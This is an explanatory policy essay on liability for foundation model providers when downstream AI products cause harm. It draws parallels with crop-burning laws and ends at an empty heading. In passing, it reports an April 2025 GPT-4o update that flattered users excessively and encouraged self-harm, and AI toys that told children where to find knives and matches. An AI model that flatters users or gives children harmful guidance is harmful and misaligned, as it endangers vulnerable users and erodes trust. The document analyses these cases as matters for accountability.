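# Holding foundation model providers accountable for harms done by downstream deployers, with lessons from crop burning in agricultural supply chains

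## From a model or a field to a harm: the two supply chains

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that others adapt for many uses. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. EU law calls them "general-purpose AI models". Most businesses that use these models rent access or download a copy, then build their own product on top. If that product injures someone, the injured person may have a claim against the business that sold it or the company that trained the model, or may have no claim against anyone able to pay. Courts, legislators and engineers are still working out when and how to connect the company that trained the model to the injury.

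Farming has an older version of the same problem. Each year farmers in many countries burn their fields. The smoke harms people who live far away, and the crop goes to large companies that did not light the fires. Governments have responded with liability laws and satellite monitoring, and some buyers have promised to refuse crops from burned land. Policymakers can compare the record of these attempts with the newer AI problem, though the parallel is imperfect because a crop moves from many farms to a few buyers, whereas a model moves from a few companies to many users.

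### The AI chain, from provider to victim

An AI teddy bear shows most of the links in the AI supply chain. Kumma, a $99 plush bear with a speaker inside, comes from FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore. The bear sends a child's speech over the internet to a language model and plays back the reply. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought one for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, and asked it about dangerous household objects. Its replies included places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes with advice to ask an adult.

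The chain behind those replies starts with the model provider, the company that trains the model and makes it available. For Kumma this was OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the bear by default. A model also needs a cloud host, a firm such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services that rents out the computers it runs on. Some chains include a modifier, who changes the model itself, usually by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning). For instance, a toy company could pay a specialist to fine-tune a model on children's stories. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of such specialists, who process data and fine-tune or monitor models for other firms and rarely deal with the public.

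The application builder writes the software around the model. For Kumma, this was FoloToy, which wrote the bear's personality, its filters and the settings that a parent can change. The deployer puts the result to use. For a toy, that is usually the same company, but if a bank installs a customer-service chatbot from a software firm, the bank is the deployer. Shops are also part of the chain. In November 2026, NBC News found that an AI plush cat described massacres and gang rape in graphic detail. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*), but Amazon was still selling it.

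The user, here a child, and the victim are at the far end of the chain. They are often the same person, but not always. If a child followed a toy bear's directions to the matches and set fire to a flat, the neighbours would be victims even though they had never seen the toy.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation "upstream" of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and calls the recipient "downstream". It describes the real structure as a network, since one firm may hold several positions: OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot. The provider behind a product can also change. Kumma's owners could switch the bear to a different model through a web page, and when Murray and colleagues asked it how to light a match, it was running on Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral.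 A parent would need to know which model the bear was using at that moment to know which provider to complain to.

### What a provider can see and stop

A provider's power over all this depends heavily on how it releases the model. A hosted model stays on servers the provider controls, and applications send it requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training, and run the model on their own machines.

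| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | The provider can ask who the customer is and what they plan to build | Anyone can take a copy without explanation |
| Use | The provider can log requests and scan them for abuse | The provider sees nothing once a copy leaves |
| Safety filters | They run on the provider's side | The person running the model can switch them off |
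| Rule-breaking | The provider can close the account | The provider has a licence to invoke but no switch to turn |
| Repairs | One fix reaches every customer | Each holder chooses whether to install the update |
| Withdrawal | The provider can take the model offline | Existing copies keep working |

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the last rows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that after an April update of GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the model excessively flattering users and encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. But it cannot reverse its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can delete a listing, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International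 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Deletion does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

Open weights have real benefits, which complicate proposals to restrict them. Outside researchers can inspect the model, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many such benefits before turning to the risks. It also notes that providers of hosted models see little of how people use them downstream, which is easy to miss in a table like the one above. The provider sees text arriving from a customer's account, but not the bear, the child's age or what the child does next.

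FoloToy's Kumma is an example. OpenAI told NPR that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its usage policy, which lists what customers are contractually forbidden to do (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*). OpenAI acted after the consumer group PIRG brought the problem to light by publishing its tests of the $99 toy. Months later FoloToy was still advertising an OpenAI model, though OpenAI said the ban stood. According to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, FoloToy might have been making a false claim, using a new account under another name, or running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and nobody outside the two companies could tell which.

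### Why farmers burn, and who buys the crop

Farmers in the hills of northern Thailand grow maize for animal feed. They harvest it mostly from October to December, then burn the leftover stalks to clear the ground before the next rainy season. They burn mainly to save money. Farmers there told the environmental news site Mongabay that fire is cheaper than hiring labourers or renting machinery, the only alternatives. Many have no money for either. In Mae Cham district, 20,878 of 42,627 bank accounts held less than 1,000 baht (about $31), according to provincial figures for 2023. As the soil wears out, yields have fallen over five years from 1,000 kilograms per rai (0.16 hectares) to between 750 and 850, and farmers borrow to plant each new crop.

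Steep land adds to the pressure to burn, because tractors cannot safely work many of the slopes. In north-west India, farmers burn because they have only a few weeks between harvesting rice in the autumn and sowing wheat in the same ground, and a fire clears a field in an afternoon. Sugar cane growers often burn the standing crop so that cutters can move through it faster. In Indonesia, both companies and smallholders have used fire to clear forest and peatland for plantations.

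The buyers are much larger than the farms. Thai maize feeds the chickens and pigs of agro-industrial groups such as Charoen Pokphand and Betagro, and Thailand is a leading exporter of pork and poultry. Local traders usually connect the farms to the feed mills, and they mix grain from different farms. A company in the mill's position is called a lead firm because it is large, solvent and located where the chain narrows from many suppliers to a few buyers. A model provider holds the same position among the businesses that build on its model.

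The most harmful particles in smoke are under 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5), small enough to travel through the air for days and penetrate deep into the lungs. Omkoi, another district of Chiang Mai province, banned maize altogether in 2017, partly to protect its air. Haze still blows in every year from maize farms elsewhere, in a burning region that stretches into Myanmar and Laos. Maize is also not the only source of PM2.5. According to a 2024 study cited by Mongabay, farmers produced 51% of the PM2.5 in Chiang Mai province during the March and April burning season, and factories, traffic and other sources produced the rest.

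### Many hands, one large firm, and a victim in the dark

In both chains, many small actors do the harm, most of them with little money and little visibility, while a large firm profits at a distance and can truthfully say it did not light the fire or design the toy. China alone has more than 1,500 AI toy companies, by Murray and colleagues' count, and a handful of providers supply models to businesses of every kind. Farmers notice the distance too. Watcharakon Jatoenpun, who grows maize in Mae Cham, told Mongabay that the people who blame farmers for the haze also eat the meat: "if you stop consuming, I'll stop producing."

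The victim usually cannot see the links in either chain. Someone coughing in Omkoi does not know whose stubble is in the air or which mill bought the grain, and the owner of an AI toy may not know whose model it runs on. Of the toys that Murray and colleagues tested, one named the AI companies behind it only in the fine print, in a list of firms that might receive the child's data, and another did not name its model on the packaging or product page. In November 2026 the BBC tested a £75 plush toy sold in Britain as My Baby Bunny. When a reporter asked it to define a word about sex, it answered with a message for someone in a suicidal crisis. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the BBC asked the website that sold the toy, industry insiders and companies it thought might be the maker, but never found out who made it. A parent, with fewer resources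 than the BBC, has little hope of finding the model provider, which is one step further back in the chain.

Firms inside the AI supply chain also have only partial knowledge. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while businesses further down the chain know how it is used but may never learn of the weaknesses, sometimes because a supplier treats them as a commercial secret.

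### Misuse, carelessness and defective models

Who should answer for a harm depends a good deal on how it happened, and downstream harms from AI fall roughly into three kinds.

Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses a model to do wrong. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The person who misuses the model is plainly responsible. Whether the provider shares the blame depends on whether it could have foreseen the abuse and done something practical to prevent it.

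In cases of carelessness, nobody intends harm, but the deployer does too little to prevent it. An example is a toymaker that puts a chatbot for adults inside a toy bear and barely tests the filters. The deployer is the natural defendant, and any case against the provider has to rest on what the provider failed to do, such as warn the deployer or ask what it was building.

The argument for holding the provider responsible is strongest when the defect is in the model itself, because even careful deployers inherit it and cannot easily find or repair it. If the April 2025 version of GPT-4o had encouraged self-harm through a third party's well-designed app, the app's maker would have had a fair complaint against OpenAI.

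Real cases can fall between these. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A victim's lawyer could argue that the modifier was careless not to test again, or that the model was defective because its safeguards were so easily weakened. People disagree in the same way about Kumma, the toy bear. OpenAI says toymakers that use its models must keep children safe. RJ Cross of PIRG, quoted by Landymore, objects that the AI companies are leaving the job to "unvetted third parties".

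### The legal ideas

Negligence is the most general basis for a claim. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused the damage. Reed and colleagues argue that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on which risks a person could foresee and what precautions they took. A toymaker can hardly deny that it could foresee children asking about matches. A claimant suing a provider might point to what its competitors do. When PIRG's testers signed up for developer access at five AI companies, only Anthropic asked what they meant to build or whether it was for minors, which is some evidence that asking is practicable.

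Product liability concerns the product sold rather than the defendant's conduct. A product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, whether because of a bad design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. In many countries the maker of a defective product is strictly liable, so the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Lawyers have long argued over whether software is a "product". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective software and components, and a model inside a toy looks much like a component.

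Courts generally assess causation in two steps. They ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act and, if not, whether the connection was close enough to hold the defendant responsible. Smoke claims often fail at the first step, because a patient in Chiang Mai cannot show that one farm's fire, among thousands of others and the city's traffic, made the difference. Some laws help claimants with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court assumes until the defendant disproves it. AI claims can also fail at the first step if nobody can establish which model produced the output. They can fail at the second because another person's deliberate wrongdoing may break the chain of causation between provider and victim. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a European debate about borrowing the approach used for medicines and chemicals, whose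 producers normally escape liability for misuse but face growing pressure to plan for misuse that they could reasonably foresee.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong. An employer, for example, must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully does in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. The rule does not normally cover harm done by independent businesses, such as most farmers and toymakers. A feed company buys the farmer's maize and a provider sells the toymaker access to a model, but neither employs the person who did the damage. The victim therefore has to prove that the lead firm was itself at fault or sold something defective, or find a statute that makes the firm pay for what others did.

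## Economic theory: when the firm behind the wrongdoer should pay

Legislators considering whether to make one firm pay for another's wrong can draw on half a century of economic theory. Economists who study accident law mainly ask how a liability rule changes behaviour before an accident. A company that must pay for harm it could have prevented cheaply has a reason to prevent it. Compensating victims also matters, but a rule that only changes who pays does not make accidents less likely.

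### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Under the Hand test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff criticised the test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They imagined a $100 accident that the injurer could avoid for $5 and the victim for $50. Under the traditional rule, a careless victim lost the whole claim, so the injurer could skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim would either spend the $50 or go uncompensated. If the victim spent the $50, avoiding the accident would cost $45 more than necessary.

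Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that courts ask only which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and then to act on the answer. They called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" and would make it pay without proof of carelessness. Courts would find this test easier to apply than working out the right precaution themselves.

For AI, the cheapest cost avoider depends on the precaution. Suppose 500 companies build apps on one hosted model that sometimes tells children where to find dangerous objects. If each company wrote its own filter for $10,000, they would spend $5 million in total. If the provider could fix the model for $1 million, it would be the cheapest cost avoider. But a toymaker among those companies already knows that its customers are children, while the provider would have to ask or guess, so the toymaker may be the cheaper avoider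 for precautions that depend on the user's age.

Calabresi and Hirschoff accepted that the party best able to weigh the costs may not be the one best able to act, and that the court must then compare their advantages. The comparison is harder when the firms don't know each other's costs. According to *Least Cost Avoidance*, a theoretical paper, neither party can then predict whom the court will blame. Each party's precautions also protect the other from liability, so both spend too little on them. In that analysis, regulation removes the problem because each party knows in advance what it must do.

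Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi's wider theory also considers how losses are spread and the cost of running the legal system. Both can favour a claim against the lead firm, because a provider can spread a loss over many customers, and one suit against it may replace dozens against small app makers.

### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company with few assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. Such people take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too readily. For example, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage.

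Both supply chains contain many judgment-proof parties, such as indebted maize farmers in Mae Cham and small AI companies. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), many AI legal services are run by early-stage companies with limited funds, and their contracts often limit what a dissatisfied client can claim.

Suppose a small deployer has $2 million in assets and sells an AI product with a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm in a year. Testing and monitoring that cost $0.2 million would cut that chance to 0.5%.

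| Who bears the loss | Expected loss without care | Expected loss with care | Saving | Worth $0.2m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole ($50m) | $1.00m | $0.25m | $0.75m | Yes |
| Deployer (its $2m) | $0.04m | $0.01m | $0.03m | No |
| Provider liable for the other $48m | $0.96m | $0.24m | $0.72m | Yes |

Care is worth more to society than it costs, but the deployer would spend $0.2 million to protect $0.03 million of its own money, so it takes none. Under strict liability, it would need about $13.3 million in assets for care to be worth the cost. Under negligence, it would need only $10 million, because a careful deployer escapes liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. Shavell proved the general version of this result. With $2 million in assets, the deployer takes no care under either rule.

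If the law makes the provider pay the remaining $48 million, the provider saves $0.72 million by spending $0.2 million. It could build the safeguards itself or pay the deployer to do the testing. Shavell listed extending liability this way among his remedies, on the conditions that the second party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A large feed company or model provider easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet for a mill that buys mixed grain from a trader, or for a provider whose model weights others have already downloaded.

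The provider may try to shift the liability back to the deployer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract between two developers can affect which of them bears the risk. The provider could demand an indemnity, a promise that the deployer will reimburse any damages the provider pays. If the deployer were a large bank, this promise would be worth the full $48 million, and the bank would have its own reason to take care. The deployer in the example could reimburse nothing, because the victim has already taken its $2 million. Indemnities therefore undo provider liability mainly where the deployer could have paid the damages anyway.

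Legislators could instead require the deployer to buy insurance for the full $50 million. If the insurer can check what precautions the deployer takes, the fair premium is $1 million without care and $0.25 million with it, so the deployer takes care. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, and Shavell showed that a fully insured company then takes no care. He expected insurers to verify equipment more easily than behaviour, such as how well a power company trains its operators. Likewise, an insurer could more easily confirm that an app has a content filter than judge how well staff review the conversations it flags.

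Insurance could also push small developers out of the market. Even if it took care, the deployer would face a yearly bill of $0.45 million, nearly a quarter of its assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements may keep out people with few assets whose activity would be worthwhile. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only $100,000, because accidents are rare. A rule that every owner must hold $2 million would exclude some who could easily pay the $100,000.

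Provider liability creates a similar pressure through prices. Serving the deployer now costs the provider $0.44 million a year in care and expected damages, so the provider will add that to its fee or turn the customer away. Society gains from losing a product whose expected harm exceeds its value. The objection is stronger when most of the benefit goes to people who pay little. A free tool that helps tenants resist unlawful eviction might be worth millions of dollars to them but bring the provider a few thousand in fees. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because a provider that gives a model away has no fee to raise.

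Even the lead firm may be unable to pay for the worst harms. A provider worth $10 billion would treat a $100 billion disaster as a $10 billion one, just as Shavell's electricity company would. For a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making the developer strictly liable up to a limit, with nobody else in the chain liable. The limit makes the risk easier to insure, but liability then gives the developer no reason to prevent damage above that limit.

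### When nobody can identify the source

Some injurers escape liability because nobody finds them. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from the judgment-proof defendant, who cannot pay full damages. Earlier writers had often treated the two as the same problem. Even a wealthy AI provider can escape liability this way if the victim cannot prove whose model produced the harmful output. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025) lists difficulties of proof among the main obstacles to holding foundation model developers liable in the United States.

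The provider's $0.72 million saving in the worked example is calculated as if victims always trace the harm to it. If they succeed only some of the time, the saving shrinks in proportion. The provider gains from taking care only if the tracing rate multiplied by $0.72 million exceeds the $0.2 million cost of care, which requires a rate above about 28%. At 25%, the saving is $0.18 million, so the provider takes no care.

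The threshold depends on the liability rule and the cost of care. If care cost $0.4 million, victims would have to trace about 56% of harms. A negligence rule would instead lower the threshold to about 21%, because a careful provider would avoid the whole $0.96 million, though victims would then have to prove carelessness. Courts could also make up for weak tracing with larger awards. If victims traced one harm in five, raising the award from $48 million to about $67 million would be just enough to restore the provider's reason to take care. But the larger awards would fall on the providers that are easiest to trace, including those that keep good records. A provider that pays only for traced harms has some reason to keep no logs and leave its outputs unmarked.

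American courts faced a similar problem with the drug DES, which doctors prescribed from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a Supreme Court of California case, Judith Sindell alleged that DES taken by her mother had given her a tumour. She had sued only a few of the about 200 companies that had made the drug from an identical formula, and after so many years she could not show which company had made her mother's pills.

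Her lawyers relied on *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards the plaintiff and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. The court made each hunter prove that his shot had not caused the injury or share liability for all of it. The judges in *Sindell* would not extend that rule to 200 companies, because the one responsible might not be among the defendants. They also refused to hold the whole industry liable for following a common safety standard, partly because the government had largely set it.

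Instead, by four votes to three, the judges adopted market-share liability. If the plaintiff sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the product, each must pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it did not make the pills in question. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell's birth. Sindell claimed that six or seven companies had made 90% of the drug. If so, the court reasoned, there was only a 10% chance that the firm responsible would escape liability. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

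Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury, and that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share.

Market-share liability would compensate victims of untraceable AI harm, but it would do less to make each provider careful. Suppose the provider in the example has 10% of the market. It pays 10% of the damages for every untraceable harm, including those its own model causes. Taking care therefore saves it only $0.072 million, and the rest of the savings go to the other providers. Care is worthwhile for the provider only if its market share is above about 28%, the same as the tracing threshold. In a market with a few very large providers, the largest might still exceed that share.

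AI models also differ far more than DES pills did. A provider with strong safeguards may have 30% of the market but cause 5% of the harm. Courts would struggle to measure market shares for open-weight models, since nobody counts how often people use downloaded copies. The most useful part of *Sindell* may be that each defendant can avoid liability by proving that its product did not cause the injury. This rule would give providers a reason to keep logs, which could show that their model had not produced the harmful output.

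### The power to refuse service

One reason to hold a lead firm liable is its wealth, and another is that wrongdoers may need its help. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Its examples of liability for other people's wrongs include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An accountant can stop a fraud by refusing to sign false accounts, even if the accountant isn't rich and has no share in the profits.

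The provider of a hosted model can act as a gatekeeper because it can close a customer's account. How much this achieves depends partly on whether the customer can switch to another model. Kumma could also run on Mistral's model, so a duty on OpenAI alone might only have sent the toymaker to a competitor. A duty on all hosted providers would work better, but customers could still switch to open-weight models. The provider of an open-weight model can refuse only before release, when it does not know who the wrongdoers will be.

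The gatekeeper also has to notice the misconduct. Regulators in several industries already require large firms to include inspection rights in contracts with their business partners, and to pressure or punish partners that break the rules. *The New Gatekeepers* describes this arrangement as a promising tool for regulators with small budgets, but warns that a badly designed version would give companies unaccountable power. Under a similar duty, an AI provider might be able to buy and test a toy that runs on its model. The provider might also refuse too many customers, because it pays if a risky customer does harm but earns only a modest fee if the customer turns out to be harmless. It could, for example, close a sex-education charity's account because it considers the subject too risky.

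Providers reply that they cannot foresee everything people will do with a general model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats tort law as useful where firms deploy AI but a poor fit for frontier AI development. One concern is that victims will sue whoever is richest. Manus, an AI agent from the Chinese startup Monica AI, used models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. A Western customer harmed by it might well sue Anthropic, whichever company was at fault. Judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would then set the first safety standards.

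The foreseeability objection is stronger against liability for every use than against liability for known faults. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, the communication scholar Hilbert (2026) would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how well it could foresee the harm. On his scheme, the developer is responsible for the model's basic behaviour and for failures that its own safety tests revealed or that were foreseeable from likely uses. He concedes that courts still lack a settled way to divide liability when many firms build one system.

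Economic theory also gives some reason to extend liability beyond foreseeable harm. A company that pays only for the risks it knew about may prefer not to look for others, and making it liable for unforeseen harm gives it a reason to look. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* notes that tort law can reach risks that regulators have not yet thought of. But this incentive works only where investigation could plausibly have found the danger. Beyond that point, liability for unforeseen harm makes releasing a model more expensive.

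### Why rules for downstream firms alone can lower safety

These objections might suggest leaving providers alone and regulating deployers, who know how people use their products. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to show how that could make products less safe. Their simplest game has a general developer, which trains the model, and a specialist, which adapts it for one market. It has four steps:

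1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or "floor", for one firm or both.
2. The two firms bargain over how to divide the revenue from the finished product.
3. The general developer chooses how much safety to build in, and pays for it.
4. The specialist sees that level and chooses how much to add, at its own expense.

Either firm can walk away, and if one does, both earn nothing. Safety is a single number, and customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution quadruples its cost. Sharing the work between two firms therefore costs less than having one do it all.

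The analysis works backward from the last move to find what each firm will do. The developer builds safety *b*, and the specialist then raises the total to *s*. With the revenue and cost constants set to one and revenue split equally, the specialist earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *b*)². Without a floor, it does best by adding 0.25, whatever the developer has done. Knowing this, the developer expects to earn (*b* + 0.25)/2 − *b*², which is highest at *b* = 0.25, so total safety is 0.5.

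Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist only, just below the 0.5 the firms were already reaching. This lets the developer contribute nothing. The specialist will do all the work to reach 0.49, because a tiny profit is better than none. The developer saves its entire cost and loses only a little revenue.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
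|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but lower floors can reduce safety more. With the same equal split, a floor of 0.38 also leads the developer to build nothing, and safety falls to 0.38. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer prefers to contribute as before, so the floor has no effect. A floor for the specialist above 0.5 raises safety, although the specialist does most of the work.

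Laufer and colleagues proved that in every game of this type where both firms receive part of the revenue, some weak floor lowers safety. They found the same effect in the 0.49 case when the firms could renegotiate the split after hearing the rule. In a larger simulation with three specialists and performance as a second feature, a floor that applied only to the specialists reduced safety in two of the three markets.

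The third row of the table shows why firms might welcome regulation. Both firms earn more when both must do more, but they can't achieve this through promises alone. Once the developer has built in 0.5, the specialist would profit most by adding only 0.25, whatever it had agreed to. The developer expects this and does less. A required minimum for each firm makes the promises credible.

In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule that applies only to specialists to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who could then relax their own checks. Laufer also cautions that the game does not evaluate any existing law or show whether liability works better than audits or taxes.

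The game leaves out several things that matter for liability. It has no victims, and it assumes customers always notice safety and pay for it, which parents buying a toy bear cannot easily do. It also assumes the specialist will obey the floor, though a nearly insolvent company might not. If the developer had cut its contribution to nothing and the specialist then ignored the 0.49 floor, the specialist would add only the 0.25 it preferred, and the product would be half as safe as it was with no rule.

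## Laws that make farmers, landholders and companies answer for fires

Economic theory suggests that liability changes behaviour only if victims can trace the harm to someone who could have prevented it and can pay for it. Laws on crop and forest fires show that these conditions are rarely all met. Singapore's statute targets companies that hold burning land abroad, Indonesia sues plantation companies over fires on their land, and India fines farmers.

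| Law | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | What the state has collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2014 act | Companies that own or occupy the land, and companies that help to run them | A fire, wind carrying its smoke towards Singapore, and a map naming the landholder | Nothing in fines for haze by late October 2026, because no court had convicted anyone |
| Indonesia, Law 32 of 2009 | Plantation and forestry companies | The damage and its cause, but not carelessness | A few per cent of the sums awarded by 2019 |
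| India, 2015 ban | Farmers | A fire in the farmer's field | Small fines, with weak enforcement after a few years |

Thailand relies mainly on burning bans aimed at farmers, and its best-known haze lawsuit had the government as the defendant.

### How Singapore presumes guilt from maps and wind

Smoke from Indonesian fires covers Singapore in bad years. In an August 2014 speech (Singapore Government, 2014), the environment minister argued that the countries whose forests were burning already had laws against the burning but did not enforce them. Singapore's *Transboundary Haze Pollution Act, 2014* therefore applies to conduct anywhere in the world that contributes to haze in Singapore.

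The act covers any "entity", which includes companies, partnerships and sole traders. An entity commits an offence if it causes or contributes to the haze, or condones burning by someone else. Condoning includes failing to prevent burning that the entity had in mind, or that was a reasonably foreseeable result of its own conduct. Until November 2026 the maximum fine was S$100,000 for each day of haze, up to S$2 million in total. Anyone in Singapore who suffers illness, property damage or lost profits because of the breach can also sue.

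Proving such a case in the ordinary way would be close to impossible, since thousands of fires may be burning at once on land that Singapore's investigators cannot visit. The act replaces much of the proof with a chain of rebuttable presumptions:

1. The prosecutor proves that there was haze in Singapore. The Singapore Government's *Singapore Sends Notices to Four Indonesian Companies* (2015) gives the threshold: the Pollutant Standards Index, an official measure of air quality, must stay at 101 or higher for 24 hours.
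2. The prosecutor proves that land outside Singapore was on fire at about that time, and that satellite and weather data show its smoke moving towards Singapore. The court then presumes that this smoke was part of the haze, even if other land was burning too.
3. If a map from a foreign government, or from certain other sources, shows that a company owns or occupies the land, the court presumes that it does.
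4. From those findings, the court presumes that the company caused the haze or condoned the burning.
5. If another company takes part in managing the landholder, the court presumes that the other company did the same.

The company can rebut each presumption. Under the 2014 wording, it could also avoid liability by proving that someone else lit the fire without its knowledge or against its wishes. This defence did not apply if that person was its employee, its contractor, or a customary landholder with whom it had a farming agreement.

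The second step removes the causation problem that makes most smoke claims fail, but a civil claimant would still have to prove that the haze caused the illness or loss.

During the 2014 debate the opposition politician Yee objected that shifting the burden of proof is especially demanding when the evidence is overseas. RSIS (2015), a Singapore school of international studies, called the presumptions "tenuous" in a commentary and hoped that regional cooperation would make them unnecessary. A good reply to Yee, at least for large companies, is that it makes sense to put the burden on the side that holds the evidence. A plantation company knows who works on its land and keeps records of its firefighting, while a prosecutor in Singapore has neither that knowledge nor those records.

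These presumptions do not cover companies that only buy from a landholder. A company "participates in the management" of a landholder if it actually takes part in running the landholder or has a comparable degree of control, and buying the landholder's wood is not enough. A prosecutor might argue that a paper mill condoned burning that it could foresee when it placed its orders, but would have to do so without the help of the presumptions. The same limit would protect most AI model providers under a law drafted this way, because they sell access to toymakers and banks but do not run them.

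### What became of the notices

Singapore first used the act during the severe haze of 2015. On 25 September the National Environment Agency (NEA) sent notices to four Indonesian companies, telling them to fight the fires on their land, stop any burning and submit plans to prevent more. It also ordered the Singapore office of Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), one of Indonesia's largest paper companies, to supply information about its subsidiaries and its suppliers' efforts to put out fires. The NEA later sent notices to two more Indonesian companies.

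*Singapore Taking Action against Firms Behind Forest Fires* (RSIS, 2016) reports that only two of the six companies had replied to NEA by April 2016, and that NEA had served a notice on a director of one of the other four. Indonesia's environment minister complained that Singapore "did not respect Indonesia", and Singapore's Ministry of the Environment and Water Resources (2016) answered that the causes of the haze were commercial. By July, Singapore was still struggling to bring anyone to court (Perry, 2016).

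By late October 2026, no company had been prosecuted under Singapore's haze law, according to CNA's *The challenges facing Singapore's haze law* (2026). Of the National Environment Agency's (NEA) six cases from 2015, two had been closed and four were still open in 2026 (Hamzah, 2026, *Which are the 10 Indonesian firms issued notices under Singapore's haze law?*). In September and October 2026, Singapore had its worst air since 2015, and NEA sent notices to ten Indonesian companies. Three of them, Bumi Andalas Permai, Bumi Mekar Hijau and Sebangun Bumi Andalas Wood Industries, had also received notices in 2015. All three supply pulpwood to Asia Pulp & Paper (APP).

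One reason is that the third step of the chain needs a map of who holds the land. In 2015 NEA sent Indonesian officials the coordinates of fires in Sumatra and asked which companies held the land. *Why is it difficult to identify companies linked to fires?* (Begum, 2026) describes the same gap eleven years later. Campaigners told the Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, that Indonesia's government had never fully disclosed which companies' land was burning, and that many companies do not publish their suppliers' boundaries. In October 2026 Indonesia's forestry ministry also restricted the use of its own mapping platform. Without boundaries, a satellite image cannot show whose land is burning, and flames can also cross from one plot to another.

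The notices did quickly lead Singapore's supermarkets to take APP's products, including its Paseo toilet paper, off their shelves in 2015. The supermarkets restocked them after the Singapore Environment Council certified them as green. In 2026 the same three suppliers were on NEA's list again, so any changes the boycott prompted either did not last or were not enough.

The old maximum fine of S$2 million was also small for a group of APP's size. It equals about eight hours of the operating profit APP reported for 2025, which was US$1.65 billion (S$2.1 billion). The expected fine was lower still, because a prosecution could fail.

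### The 2026 amendments

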